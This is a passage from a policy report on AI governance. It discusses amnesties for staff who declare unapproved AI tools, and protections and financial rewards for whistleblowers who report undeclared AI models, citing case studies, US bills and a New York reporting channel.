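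If managers ban every tool that staff declare, colleagues will learn to keep quiet. The agency should decide quickly whether to approve, replace or stop each tool, and explain why. It should also set a closing date for the amnesty and search for undeclared tools afterwards, since people who expect another amnesty can wait for it. The amnesty should cover breaking the rule on approved tools, but not deliberate misuse of a person's records.

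### Protecting and paying whistleblowers

Whistleblowers matter most where technical searches are weak, such as inside AI companies. If 12 researchers know about an undeclared model and each independently has a 3 percent chance of reporting it, there is a 31 percent chance that at least one will. If better protection doubles each person's chance to 6 percent, the chance of at least one report rises to 52 percent. The real chance is probably lower because colleagues influence one another.

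*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and found that between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. At least 87 percent appeared to have moral motives, while money played a part in 27 percent of cases, even though rewards were rarely available. The sample came from lists of well-known whistleblowers, all of whom had spoken up successfully, so it can't show how many employees who stayed silent would have spoken up if offered protection or money.

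Better evidence on rewards comes from US health care. The False Claims Act pays whistleblowers who sue companies for overbilling the government. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis (2023) estimates that settlements of $1.9 billion deterred enough fraud to save Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, nearly $19 billion.

That scheme would be hard to copy for AI inventories, because there is usually no stolen money to recover and share when a chatbot goes unlisted. Beri and Baker propose paying AI whistleblowers a percentage of the resulting sanction, perhaps the 10 to 30 percent that US financial regulators pay. That could work for reports about companies, but whistleblowers would get nothing for reporting an agency that nobody fines.

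Even in a case against a company, the reward may be too small. A $1 million fine would bring a reward of $100,000 to $300,000. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in company shares by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after media coverage. The paper calls on Congress to state explicitly that taking back an employee's shares counts as retaliation. That would probably help someone in Kokotajlo's position more than a modest reward.

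The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would offer protection but no monetary awards, as Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law. This matters for internal models, which developers can often legally leave out of their reports. In June 2026, senators proposed similar protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

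Sayidali and colleagues note that these bills would still not cover unpaid outside testers. The bills would also stop a company from enforcing a secrecy agreement against a whistleblower, but they wouldn't penalise the company for imposing one. An employee who doesn't know the agreement is unenforceable may never speak up. US financial regulators already treat the agreement itself as a violation, and Congress could do the same for AI.

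A regulator can make reporting easier without a new law. In September 2026, New York's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure website that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Crowell & Moring report that in November she set up a unit to enforce the state's AI safety laws. If a complaint named a model and the team using it, the unit could ask the developer specific questions.
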